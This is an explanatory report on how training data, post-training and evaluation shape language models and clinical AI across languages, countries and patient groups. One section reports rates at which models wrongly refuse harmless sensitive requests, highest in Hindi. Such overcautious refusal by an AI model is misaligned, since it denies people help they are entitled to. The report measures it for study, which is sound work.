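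The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. Post-training also uses data, and the comparison can't show whether people, company rules or text from other models caused the shifts. Alibaba may have wanted a model that sides with China, or the preference may be a side effect of training for something else. Bladon and Bent's description of Qwen's pretraining text as mainly Chinese is also doubtful, because Takase and Honda's samples of the later Qwen 3 were mostly English. If Qwen 2.5 also learned largely from English, its base model's neutrality is less surprising and is weaker evidence that Chinese text has no effect.

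### How both findings can be true

Waight and colleagues changed the pretraining text and kept post-training the same, while Bladon and Bent kept pretraining the same to see what post-training added. A large effect from one stage would not make the other unimportant.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a favourable or an unfavourable answer about some government, which means log-odds of 0. State media in the pretraining text raises the log-odds to +1, so the model answers favourably 73% of the time. Post-training then lowers them by 3, to −2, and 12% of answers are favourable. Without the state media, 5% would have been. Users would see a critical chatbot in either case, but the state media would have more than doubled the share of favourable answers. This example assumes that the two effects add in log-odds, which real effects may not do.

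Results from each paper support the other's claim. In Bladon and Bent's tests, all seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction about one time in 64. A shift towards China would be expected if the Chinese text used in pretraining were more favourable to it. But most of the shifts were small, and the translations may have contributed to them, because Bladon and Bent had Claude write the Chinese versions in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency.

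Waight and colleagues found that scripted news from state media had less influence on the model's Chinese answers when they translated their post-training examples into Chinese. A plausible explanation is that post-training in English leaves a model's Chinese answers closer to its pretraining text. In that case, web text would have the most influence on a model's answers in languages that developers neglect in post-training.

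The two studies also covered different topics. Waight and colleagues asked about leaders, elections and courts, which state media covers constantly. Bladon and Bent asked who was right in invented disputes, such as one between China and Indonesia, and left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen. A model could easily learn the Communist Party's account of its own elections without learning to side with China in a dispute over a fishing boat.

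A better experiment would be to train four versions of one model. The pretraining data would include state media for two versions and exclude it for the other two. One of each pair would then be trained on feedback from raters in China and the other on feedback from raters in the United States. Researchers could measure the effect of each stage and whether it depends on the other. As a cheaper first step, Bladon and Bent suggest testing open models such as OLMo, whose developers release versions from successive stages of training.

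For now, the evidence that pretraining text can change a model's political answers is stronger than the evidence that post-training can outweigh that effect, because Waight and colleagues controlled the text the models were trained on. The evidence for post-training comes mostly from one striking case, Qwen, with weaker support from the other six.

### Do models share the values of their developers' countries?

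*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, February 2026) reached a simpler conclusion, that models reflect the values of the countries where companies develop them. The researchers asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They then converted the answers into scores on six dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power.

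The American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people do on all six dimensions. But this comparison used only the statements the two groups of models had disagreed on. If two groups agree on 95 statements out of 100, comparing them on only the other five will make them look much further apart than they are.

The paper also reports scores for all the statements, and these look very different. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average for the American models in English and the average for the Chinese models in Chinese were never more than 0.23 apart. On every dimension, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 differed more from each other than the American average did from the Chinese one. Negru and colleagues point out that DeepSeek scored close to the American models on acceptance of unequal power and highest of the four models on indulgence.

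The method is also partly circular, because the same four models decided what agreeing with each statement would reveal about a person's values. People reviewed only 56 of the statements. The study is therefore weak evidence against Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people.

Negru and colleagues suspect that post-training gives models their values. They think developers are unlikely to deliberately and substantially manipulate pretraining data, given how large and varied the web is. They didn't test either idea.

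At least one developer seems to have edited its pretraining data for cultural reasons. According to Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, the makers of DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, filtered out text that reflected specifically American views, and the model then did worse on tests of alignment with American values. One would expect lower scores if the filter worked, but measuring its effect would require an otherwise identical model trained without it. Removing American views also doesn't add Chinese ones, so a model could lose an American opinion about gun ownership without gaining another in its place.

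The filter also makes the two stages less distinct, because developers choose both the post-training examples and the parts of the web a model is first trained on.

### Whose voice the data carries

On some political subjects, almost a quarter of the Chinese documents share wording with articles that the state scripted or selected. A developer who collected more Chinese web text to serve Chinese speakers better would probably improve the model's knowledge of cooking, slang and family life, but the same text could move the model's political views toward the government's without bringing them closer to the people's.

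Barriers elsewhere can make this worse. Waight and colleagues note that state outlets often publish for free, while independent newspapers charge readers and, in some cases, sue AI companies for using their work. If a language had 100 political articles online, 20 from the state and 80 from independent newspapers, putting 60 of the independent ones behind a paywall would raise the state's share of what a crawler can collect from 20% to 50%, even though the government had published nothing new. The newspapers have good reasons to charge, but doing so keeps their readers' side of the argument out of the training data.

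Government influence on a model's answers sometimes helps users. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies influence chatbots' answers in a similar way. A parent who asks in Latvian when a baby's next injection is due should get the Latvian schedule, and it helps if the health ministry's text has reached the model. This influence becomes a problem when the question is about the government itself.

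Post-training gives a population a second way to influence a model, through the people who write the sample answers, rate the replies and set the rules. But supplying raters doesn't guarantee influence. If Kenyan workers rated thousands of answers by following guidelines that a company wrote in California, their ratings would reflect the company's views more than their own.

This second route could correct some of what state media does to the first, as the experiment with Chinese post-training examples suggests. However, the open post-training sets that Sahu and colleagues examined had little cultural content, and other raters can easily outvote a small group. The choice of raters also brings back the original problem, because raters in Beijing may avoid criticizing the Party for fear of the consequences. Chinese speakers in Taipei, Singapore or Vancouver can be more candid, but they live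 under different governments and often hold different views. A developer has to decide which of these raters should represent a user in Chengdu, and that user will probably never know that anyone made the choice.

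## Tests of accuracy and safety across languages

Many questions people ask chatbots, such as how much paracetamol a small child can take, have right answers. A model can get these wrong even if its responses reflect the user's values. To find out whether it makes more errors in some languages than in others, developers mostly test it on the same questions in each language. They usually use Global-MMLU, which extends an English multiple-choice test of general knowledge to 42 languages.

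### Exam scores in 42 languages

Anthropic published results by language for its own models and leading models from OpenAI and Google when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in early 2026.

| Correct answers on Global-MMLU | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.0% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 90.2% | 90.9% | 92.5% |
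| 12 low-resource languages | 83.8% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Amharic | 86.7% | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| Igbo | 76.7% | 85.3% | 88.1% |

All three models did almost as well in mid-resource languages, such as Bengali, Telugu and Lithuanian, as in French or German. Their scores dropped sharply only in the 12 low-resource languages, nine of which are African. This fits the theory that each extra record helps less than the last, since more text seems to make little difference to exam scores once a language has a moderate amount.

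The gap in percentage points understates the difference between the languages. Sonnet 4.6 got 7.1% of the questions wrong in English and 23.3% in Igbo, more than three times as many. Lucky guesses also narrow the gap. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random from four options on the rest, its expected score is k + 0.25(1 − k). On that assumption, Sonnet 4.6 answered about 91% of the questions correctly without guessing in English and 69% in Igbo, a gap of 22 points instead of 16.

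The amount of text online can't explain all the differences in the table. Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 in Igbo, although Google and Anthropic can crawl much the same public web. Google may have private sources of Igbo, or it may keep more of the Igbo it finds. Sonnet 4.6 also scored 10 points higher in Kyrgyz than in Igbo, which has several times as many speakers. Kyrgyz is related to Turkish. Nepali, the highest-scoring of the 12 languages at 89.1%, shares a script and much vocabulary with Hindi. Having a close relative with much text online probably helps a language, and Igbo doesn't have one.

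Tests of a wider range of models do show a link between accuracy in a language and the amount of text available in it. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models, most of them open, in 13 languages besides English, using Global-MMLU questions that require no local knowledge. The more digital resources a language had, the smaller its disadvantage relative to English, with a correlation of 0.84. Their averages imply that a model answering 80% of typical questions correctly in English would answer about 70% correctly in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese or French and 54% in Telugu or Nepali. This agrees with the correlation Azime and colleagues found for African languages and has the same weakness, since languages with little text also tend to differ from English in other ways.

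### Is the gap closing, and for whom?

The gap between English and other languages on this kind of exam has nearly closed for the best models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, gives each model's scores in other languages as percentages of its score in English. The table combines the guide's figures with those from an older edition.

| Score relative to English | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
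|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Larger models* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 89.3% | 85.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96.7% | 95.2% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| *Small, cheap models* | | | | |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 80.1% | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

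The two editions used different translations of the exam, so the older rows aren't strictly comparable with the newer ones. But the gap also narrowed on Global-MMLU alone. The Yoruba score of Opus 4.6, from early 2026, was 87% of its English score, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5.5. Earlier models did much worse. On one test OpenAI reported in 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 in English and 6.1 in Amharic.

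The amount of Yoruba on the web is unlikely to have grown enough within a year to explain the latest gains. Anthropic said in early 2026 that it was working to improve its models in low-resource languages, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists text generated by other models among the model's training data. Anthropic hasn't published what caused the gains. But a developer can apparently close most of a gap in exam scores between languages without a language's speakers supplying much more text, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that a model's failures follow its training data.

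The same system card gives only an average for Global-MMLU, 94.0% across 42 languages. An average can hide poor performance in one language. If a model scored 20 points lower in one language than in all the others, its average would fall by less than half a point.

People who use smaller models have gained less. Haiku 5.5 still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English. The scores also come from models set to reason at maximum effort, which costs more and takes longer. Switching reasoning off lowered Sonnet 4.6's average on Global-MMLU by about seven points. *MGAL* (2026), a test of models on long documents, found that large open models matched commercial ones in higher-resource languages but fell behind in lower-resource ones, with small open models furthest behind. A clinic that needs to run a free model on its own computer because its internet connection is poor will therefore probably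 see a wider gap than the one in Anthropic's top row.

Picking one of four answers is also easier than writing. In tests by Azime and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored about 5 points lower in African languages than in English at sorting texts by topic, but 23 points lower at mathematics and 26 points lower at translation. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated text through sequences of languages. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones, where the runner-up scored 64.4.

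Translation is also improving. *M-GATE* (2026) compared models by release date and found that average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 in high-resource ones. The gap narrowed partly because a score of 0.82 has little room to rise. The best recent models score about 0.74 in low-resource languages, still below the 0.82 that the earliest models averaged in high-resource ones.

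The gap seems hardest to close for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) translated a benchmark for agents into ten languages and gave seven agents three attempts at each task. The share of tasks they completed at least once was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English, and larger models did not have smaller gaps. Most of the gap came from failures in coordinating tools rather than in calculation.

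Small misunderstandings may be adding up over long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 98% of the time in another language. If one mistake ruins a 20-step task, the agent will finish 82% of tasks in English and 67% in the other language. This is only a rough estimate, because real agents can notice and repair some mistakes. Still, a model could score almost equally well on exams in both languages and be much less useful as an assistant in one of them.

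### What a sentence costs

Language models process text in tokens, and companies usually charge developers by the token. Developers typically build the list of tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. Common English words soon become single tokens, but words in a language with little text in the sample stay in fragments.

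The sentence "The baby has a fever." has 21 characters of one byte each. A tokenizer built largely from English would probably divide it into six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The Amharic version, ሕፃኑ ትኩሳት አለው።, has 13 characters including spaces, but 11 of them take three bytes each, for a total of 35 bytes. It would need 35 tokens if the tokenizer had not learned to join any Amharic bytes, or about 13 if it had learned a token for every character. The Amharic sentence would therefore need between two and six times as many tokens as the English one.

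The extra tokens also slow replies and reduce how much text a model can take in at once. At a ratio of six Amharic tokens to one English token, a medical history that uses a sixth of the model's limit in English would use all of it in Amharic.

This disadvantage follows from the training data more directly than most others, because the sample of text used to train the tokenizer determines which pieces of words it joins. It is also among the easier problems to fix, since a developer can put more Amharic in the sample without collecting new text. Some developers have done much more of this than others. One leading company's tokenizer can need several times as many tokens as another's for the same passage of Tamil.

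### What translated exams leave out

A translated test contains only questions that someone chose to ask in the original language. The English test behind Global-MMLU includes American law and history, so a Yoruba version tests whether a model can answer questions about the US Constitution in Yoruba. A model could pass using facts learned from English and enough Yoruba to recognize them, without knowing anything that only Yoruba speakers have written down.

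A model can therefore score well on such an exam without knowing about local matters. The nurse in Addis Ababa may need to know which malaria drug Ethiopian guidelines recommend this year, or what patients mean by a particular name for an illness. A translated American exam would not test either. A population that supplied no data could appear well served on every question and still find the model useless for much of its daily life.

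Translation errors can also make the gap between languages look too large, since a garbled question is hard to answer in any language. Costa-jussà found that faulty translation affected at least 6.4% of the combinations of task and language. Translated exams may therefore exaggerate a model's weakness in a language, while also failing to show how little it knows about the place where the language is spoken.

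Local people can write their own tests instead. MILU, for example, covers ten Indian languages and English with questions that draw on Indian culture. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.7% in English, 92.8% in Hindi and 87.0% in Malayalam, its weakest language. Gemini 3 Pro reached 96.3% in Hindi. These scores are high, but the questions may be harder in some languages than in others.

India has a large exam industry that puts many questions online, which makes such a test easier to build and perhaps easier for a model to pass. Many other languages have no such test. Zhang and colleagues had few local questions for some of the languages in their test, partly because little was available online. According to Azime and colleagues, African languages outside FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences in 200 languages, lack even a standard test that would allow a comparison. FLORES-200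 covers 57 of the more than 2,000 languages spoken in Africa. The shortage of text in the other languages probably makes models perform worse in them, and it also prevents researchers from measuring the difference.

### Where knowledge crosses between languages

Models carry knowledge across languages. Sonnet 4.6 answered 86.7% of the Global-MMLU questions correctly in Amharic, and it can't have learned most of those facts from the small amount of Amharic text online. This transfer is the main reason being walled off harms a population less than its share of the data would suggest.

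Local knowledge is a harder test because much of it exists only in the local language. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model retrieves it more easily in that language or in English. They gave each model two sets of questions, each in both languages. One set was the general questions from Global-MMLU. The other came mostly from local exams, and native speakers confirmed that it concerned local culture. They then calculated a difference in differences,

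knowledge gap = (L₁ − E₁) − (L₂ − E₂),

where L and E are the model's ability in the local language and in English, 1 marks the local questions and 2 the general ones. Ability is on the log-odds scale, adjusted for how hard the questions are. Subtracting the second bracket takes out the model's general weakness in the language.

Every model in the study's main comparison did better in English on general questions, by an average of 0.79. On local questions, models did better in Chinese (by 0.48) and French (0.42) than in English, but worse in most other languages. In Telugu and Nepali, models did worse than in English by 0.27 on local questions and by 1.22 on general ones. The difference between these two figures is the knowledge gap, which was 0.95 in favour of the local languages. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

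Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have local knowledge but can't use it well because they are weak in the local language. If so, improving a model's Telugu might help it use facts it has already learned about Telugu-speaking regions.

The study's method probably exaggerates the effect. Translation errors would lower local-language scores on the general questions, which were originally written in English, and English scores on the local questions, which were originally written in the local language. Both would increase the measured knowledge gap. Native speakers removed bad translations of the local questions, but even a good translation can replace the familiar name of a dish or festival with an unfamiliar phrase. The study also excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, so it reveals little about languages that a model barely knows.

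A developer's location also seems to matter. For six models from China, the knowledge gap in Chinese was 1.44, compared with 0.74 for models from elsewhere. Two models from the United Arab Emirates and three from France had similar advantages in Arabic and French, though these samples are small. These companies may have better access to local text, which would support the claim that barriers matter, or they may try harder in their own language.

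Training on another language can also change how a model represents English concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They measured where each model placed 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. The placements differed more between bilingual and English-only models than between English-only models trained from different random starting points. The difference remained when both kinds of model had seen the same amount of English.

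The researchers controlled the training, so this is strong evidence that a second language changes a model internally. But it is weak evidence about what users see, because the models had only 310 million parameters and the researchers measured internal representations instead of answers. A model might place "wedding dress" a little closer to red and still describe a white dress when users ask.

### When sources in two languages disagree

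A chatbot with web access can read foreign pages for a user, so a fact may reach people even if it was never in the training data. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, tested how well this works with about 12,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia. The questions were about facts that editors had added to an article in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali but that were missing from the English article. The researchers used only facts that were newer than a model's training data and that the model couldn't supply from memory. Each model received both articles and answered the same question in each language.

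When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five commercial models generally found it in the other article, whichever language the question was in. Three open models with about 8 billion parameters each scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English. Users of the better models can therefore still get facts that are missing from one language's sources.

Ki and colleagues also made the two articles conflict by changing a detail in the English one, such as a date or a name. All eight models then tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original answer 56 percentage points more often when the question was in the other language than when it was in English.

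Suppose a Bengali article gives March as the month when a bridge opened and the English article gives May. A Bengali speaker would usually get the answer March and an English speaker May, and neither would necessarily learn that the sources disagree. Ki and colleagues also swapped the articles' roles, putting the original fact in English and the altered one in the other language. GPT-5.5 gave the original answer 76.5% of the time when the questions were in English and 20.4% when the same questions were in the other languages. So a preference for or against English doesn't by itself explain the models' answers.

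Favoring articles in the user's language can be sensible, since local editors often know more about local subjects, such as a bridge. It is more worrying when a language has few editors or a government controls what they can publish, because its speakers would get the weaker account without a warning. Favoring these articles could also contribute to the political differences between Chinese and English answers, though those differences also appear when a model is given no articles.

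Further training sharply reduced the preference. In one open model, the difference between languages fell from 63 points to 1.5. But this training required examples where the right article was already known. When nobody knows which is right, Ki and colleagues would rather have the model report the conflict, which is probably what most users would want.

### Unsafe answers and wrong refusals

A model can fail people by helping with a dangerous request or by refusing a harmless one. Anthropic measured both failures in seven languages, using requests that broke its rules and harmless requests that touched on sensitive subjects.

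| | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsafe answers* | | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.42% | 1.59% | 2.02% | 2.73% | 2.98% | 1.87% | 2.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61% | 0.72% | 0.90% | 0.71% | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.20% |
| *Wrong refusals* | | | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
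| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.43% | 0.45% | 0.94% |

Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers least often in English and about twice as often in Korean. Its successor gave fewer unsafe answers in every language, and the fewest in Hindi. But it also refused harmless requests more often, and most often in Hindi, at more than four times the English rate.

All these rates are low, and a Hindi speaker might ask a hundred sensitive questions before one is wrongly refused. People who mostly ask about recipes would see even fewer wrong refusals. The refusals matter more to someone who regularly asks about drug doses or domestic violence.

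None of the seven languages is among the 12 low-resource languages in Anthropic's exam results. The safety test therefore covers languages in which the model was already competent. A good safety score in Igbo would be harder to interpret, because a model that misunderstands a dangerous request will often give a harmless answer. Researchers would need to check both whether the model understood the request and whether its reply was safe.

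Developers often use machine translation to build safety tests, but it is least reliable in the languages that most need testing. Azime and colleagues warn that this could let problems in these languages go unnoticed. They judge 15 African languages, including Amharic, Yoruba and Igbo, ready for safety benchmarks now, so a lack of suitable languages is a poor reason to exclude African languages altogether.

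### English in Lagos and London

Exam scores reported by language do not distinguish between people who speak the same language in different countries. A mother in Lagos and a mother in London might both ask in English when their baby's second set of vaccinations is due. The usual answer is ten weeks in Nigeria and twelve in Britain. A model that answers "twelve weeks" in perfect English would be wrong for the mother in Lagos, but its English score on Global-MMLU would be the same for both women.

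Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better than Others*, compared populations instead of languages. They used text from known locations to measure how well two families of models, OPT and BLOOM, represented people in different parts of the world. Both represented American and British populations well and South and Southeast Asian populations poorly.

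BLOOM was trained on dozens of languages and OPT mostly on English, yet the two models had largely the same skew. This suggests that adding languages doesn't by itself correct the imbalance between the populations who speak them. Economic, geographic and sociolinguistic factors did not fully explain the skew. The amount of text each population had online, which is only loosely related to national wealth, could explain part of the rest. Both models date from 2022, so these results describe older systems. The large gains since then in Yoruba and Bengali don't show whether the skew between populations has also shrunk.

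Locally written tests come closer to measuring this, but their questions usually reveal the country. Zhang and colleagues began each local question with the name of the country it concerned. A test of the model's default would use real questions that parents in Lagos and London typed in English, with no country added, and would grade each answer by the rules in the parent's country. The best reply to the vaccination question might be to ask which country the baby is in.

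People who speak the same language also differ in what they can do about a poor answer. A Yoruba speaker who gets a clumsy reply from a small model can often switch to English, as many educated Nigerians do. The grammar will improve and the facts may too, but the model will have fewer clues that the user is in Nigeria. Somebody who speaks only Yoruba can't switch, and published scores by language can't show how many such people there are or whether they use the model.

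## Clinical AI tested on patients unlike those it learned from

In medicine, researchers can test fairly directly whether a system works for people who supplied none of its data. A biopsy or later diagnosis can often show whether the system was right, and doctors' results on the same cases indicate how hard those cases were.

### Deployed systems at home and elsewhere

The average accuracies of 82.9% near home and 74.1% elsewhere come from the broadest comparison, a review of deployed medical AI by Chen and colleagues. They used software to sort 296,499 articles published from 1998 to January 2024 and checked the results by hand. Of the 510 studies of systems that regulators had approved or clinics were using, 339 left out necessary details about the patients or the system's performance. The remaining 171 covered 209,772 patients.

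Most of these patients lived in richer countries. Of the 164 studies set in a single country, 47 were in China and 31 in the United States. Only eight were in lower-middle-income countries, and none were in low-income ones. Even in China and the United States, the patients came mainly from affluent areas.

The table compares the systems with clinicians who judged the same cases. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the systems and clinicians were equally accurate.

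| Patients | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as the developers | 82.9% | 77.3% | under 0.001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| China and the United States | 83.2% | 77.7% | under 0.001 |
| All other countries | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.23 |
| White and Asian | 82.0% | 78.1% | under 0.001 |
| Black and multiracial | 79.7% | 79.2% | 0.93 |
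| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | under 0.001 |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

The AI systems beat the clinicians by 5.6 percentage points in settings similar to those in their training data, but trailed them by 2.2 points in other settings. The clinicians did about equally well in both, so harder cases probably don't explain the drop, although the two kinds of setting involved different systems and diseases.

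Chen and colleagues suggest that mature systems lose their lead on unfamiliar patients but still perform about as well as a human, which a p-value of 0.45 can't establish. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the systems' true performance on unfamiliar patients between about eight points below the clinicians' and about four above. In lower-middle-income countries the AI was 5.5 points behind, but that figure rests on at most eight studies. The differences in AI accuracy between the larger and smaller patient groups were not statistically significant either. The review is therefore decent evidence that an AI system's lead over clinicians doesn't reliably carry over to unfamiliar patients, but weak evidence about how any particular group fares.

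The review also can't isolate the effect of a national border, because "elsewhere" includes other cities in the same country. A system that moved from Shanghai to Chengdu would count the same as one that moved from Boston to Dhaka. Where a study didn't report race, Chen and colleagues inferred it from the country, which would probably label a Black patient in London as White. The search ended in January 2024, so the review includes little about medical uses of large language models.

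Where doctors are overworked and badly equipped, a system that matches local clinicians may still perform poorly. But many patients have no specialist, and a system that no longer outperforms a competent radiologist could still help those whose scans nobody would otherwise read. Tanzania has 60 radiologists for more than 58 million people (Marey, Ambrozaite and colleagues, 2025, *A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs*).

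### Following one model to a new hospital

Testing the same model on patients from where it was trained and on patients from elsewhere avoids comparing different systems. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six studies since 2022 that did this for diagnosis from CT or MRI scans and met its other criteria. The main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The median fall in AUC on patients from elsewhere was only about 0.03.

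Researchers tested one model for detecting fractures in the neck on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity (the share of fractures it caught) stayed at about 85%, but its specificity (the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly cleared) fell from 94% to 70%.

The test included just 50 patients with fractures and 50 without, and 15 of the 50 without got a false alarm. With numbers this small, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, but even 81% is well below 94%. The cause is less certain. Suleman and colleagues suggest that older spines look different or that the scans differed in quality.

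They also describe performance as consistently lower on outside data, but their own table doesn't quite support this. For example, the specificity of a chest CT model rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. Losses are common, but their size is hard to predict. In a larger review that they cite, 81% of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC.

Results in cancer care are similarly mixed. *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* (Salazar-Garcés, Morales-Urrutia et al., 2026) describes a model that predicts how patients will respond to a class of breast cancer drugs. Its developers built it with American clinical and genomic data from 980 patients, then tested it on 343 patients in China. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.9956 to 0.9795, but the share of patient pairs the model ranked wrongly rose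 from 0.4% to 2.1%. China has many well-equipped cancer hospitals, so the result is a poor guide to what would happen in Ethiopia or Nepal.

Systems that recommend treatments have had more trouble. In a study of 638 patients in India, IBM's Watson for Oncology agreed with local specialists on treatment for 80% of cancers that hadn't spread but only 45% of those that had. Disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since specialists may reject a drug because their patients can't get it. In that case the system lacks information about the clinic that more medical records alone might not supply. The figures are also uncertain. The review lists three papers, each on 638 Indian patients, that put overall agreement at 73%, about 90% and 93%.

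AI systems are rarely tested on outside data in poorer countries. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* found that external validation was the most advanced stage reached by 100 of 305 studies from China, four of 46 from lower-middle-income countries, and none of five from low-income countries. One of those five had gone further and put a system into use, in a 2022 trial of eye screening with 136 people in Rwanda. The review by Chen and colleagues includes no low-income country, perhaps because the Rwandan trial studied whether patients followed up on referrals, not the system's accuracy. A country can therefore be missing from the evidence on accuracy even when its patients already encounter AI.

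### How disease rates change what a result means

A test can keep the same sensitivity and specificity in a new place and still become much less useful. The chance that a positive result is right is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of tested people who have the disease.

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and the test catches 90 of them. It also gives false alarms for 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. In a clinic where 1% have the disease, the test catches nine of the ten ill patients and gives 99 false alarms, so a positive result is right about 8% of the time.

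A fall in specificity can do similar damage. If 10% of trauma patients had a neck fracture, about 61% of the fracture model's positive results would be right at its original accuracy, compared with 24% at its accuracy on the older patients. In the study, half the patients had fractures, so about three-quarters of the positive results were right. Doctors who read only that figure would greatly underestimate the share of alarms that would be false when 10% of patients have fractures.

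Disease rates vary widely between research datasets. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six collections of chest X-rays. Collapsed lungs appeared in 0.3% of images from Alicante in Spain, 3.4% from Boston and 28.4% in a collection from Bethesda, Maryland. If a model had 90% sensitivity and specificity, its positive results would be right about 3% of the time at the Alicante rate and 78% of the time at the Bethesda rate. But another collection from Bethesda had a rate of 4.7%, so much of the variation must come from how researchers assembled the images.

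More training data from a low-prevalence population would remove this problem only if it made the model more accurate. But a clinic can raise the system's alarm threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases. The AUC is little help in choosing a threshold because it summarizes performance across all of them. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (2026), a commentary on exporting medical AI to poorer countries, warns that a good AUC can hide unequal errors at the threshold a clinic uses.

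In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025), researchers tested a commercial tool for adults on children and improved its performance, especially for younger children, by setting new thresholds. Part of the problem was therefore the adult thresholds, not what the model had learned. Setting new thresholds still required some data from children, though probably much less than training a new model would.

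### Skin tone and the camera

Large collections of skin images show mostly light skin, so dermatology is a natural place to look for the effects of underrepresenting some patients in training data. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined six studies that reported results by skin tone. The AUC was 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. This means that when the systems compared a patient who had the condition with one who didn't, they ranked the two in the wrong order 11% of the time for lighter skin and 18% of the time for darker skin.

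The same review found an even larger gap between settings. The AUC was 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 for smartphone images. If images of darker skin came more often from phones or busy general practices, image quality would explain part of the skin-tone gap, but the pooled results can't separate the two effects.

Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, tried to control for the scarcity of darker-skin images by training one model on images of lighter skin and another on the same number of images of darker skin. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), a review, reports that each set had 150 images of the skin cancers melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The model for lighter skin had higher sensitivity and specificity, and both its positive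 and negative results were more often right.

Equal numbers of images therefore didn't produce equal accuracy in this experiment. But 150 images are very few, and the two sets showed different people's lesions. Melanomas in people with dark skin are more often on the palms and soles, where they can look different from melanomas elsewhere. The images of darker skin may also have been blurrier or shown rarer forms of the diseases. The experiment is better evidence that equal representation doesn't guarantee equal accuracy than that dark skin is inherently harder for AI.

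*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), which covers the magnified images dermatologists use, reports that the effect of pigmentation is still hard to separate from the effects of lesion type, body site, image capture and patient selection. Researchers could learn more by photographing each patient with both a specialist camera and a phone, and by matching lesions by type and body site across skin tones. They could then vary the share of darker skin in the training data and see how much of the gap between skin tones remained. They also have reason to record the clinic as well as the patient, because Alloula and colleagues earlier found that a skin-lesion model lost almost 10% of its accuracy on images from a source missing from retraining.

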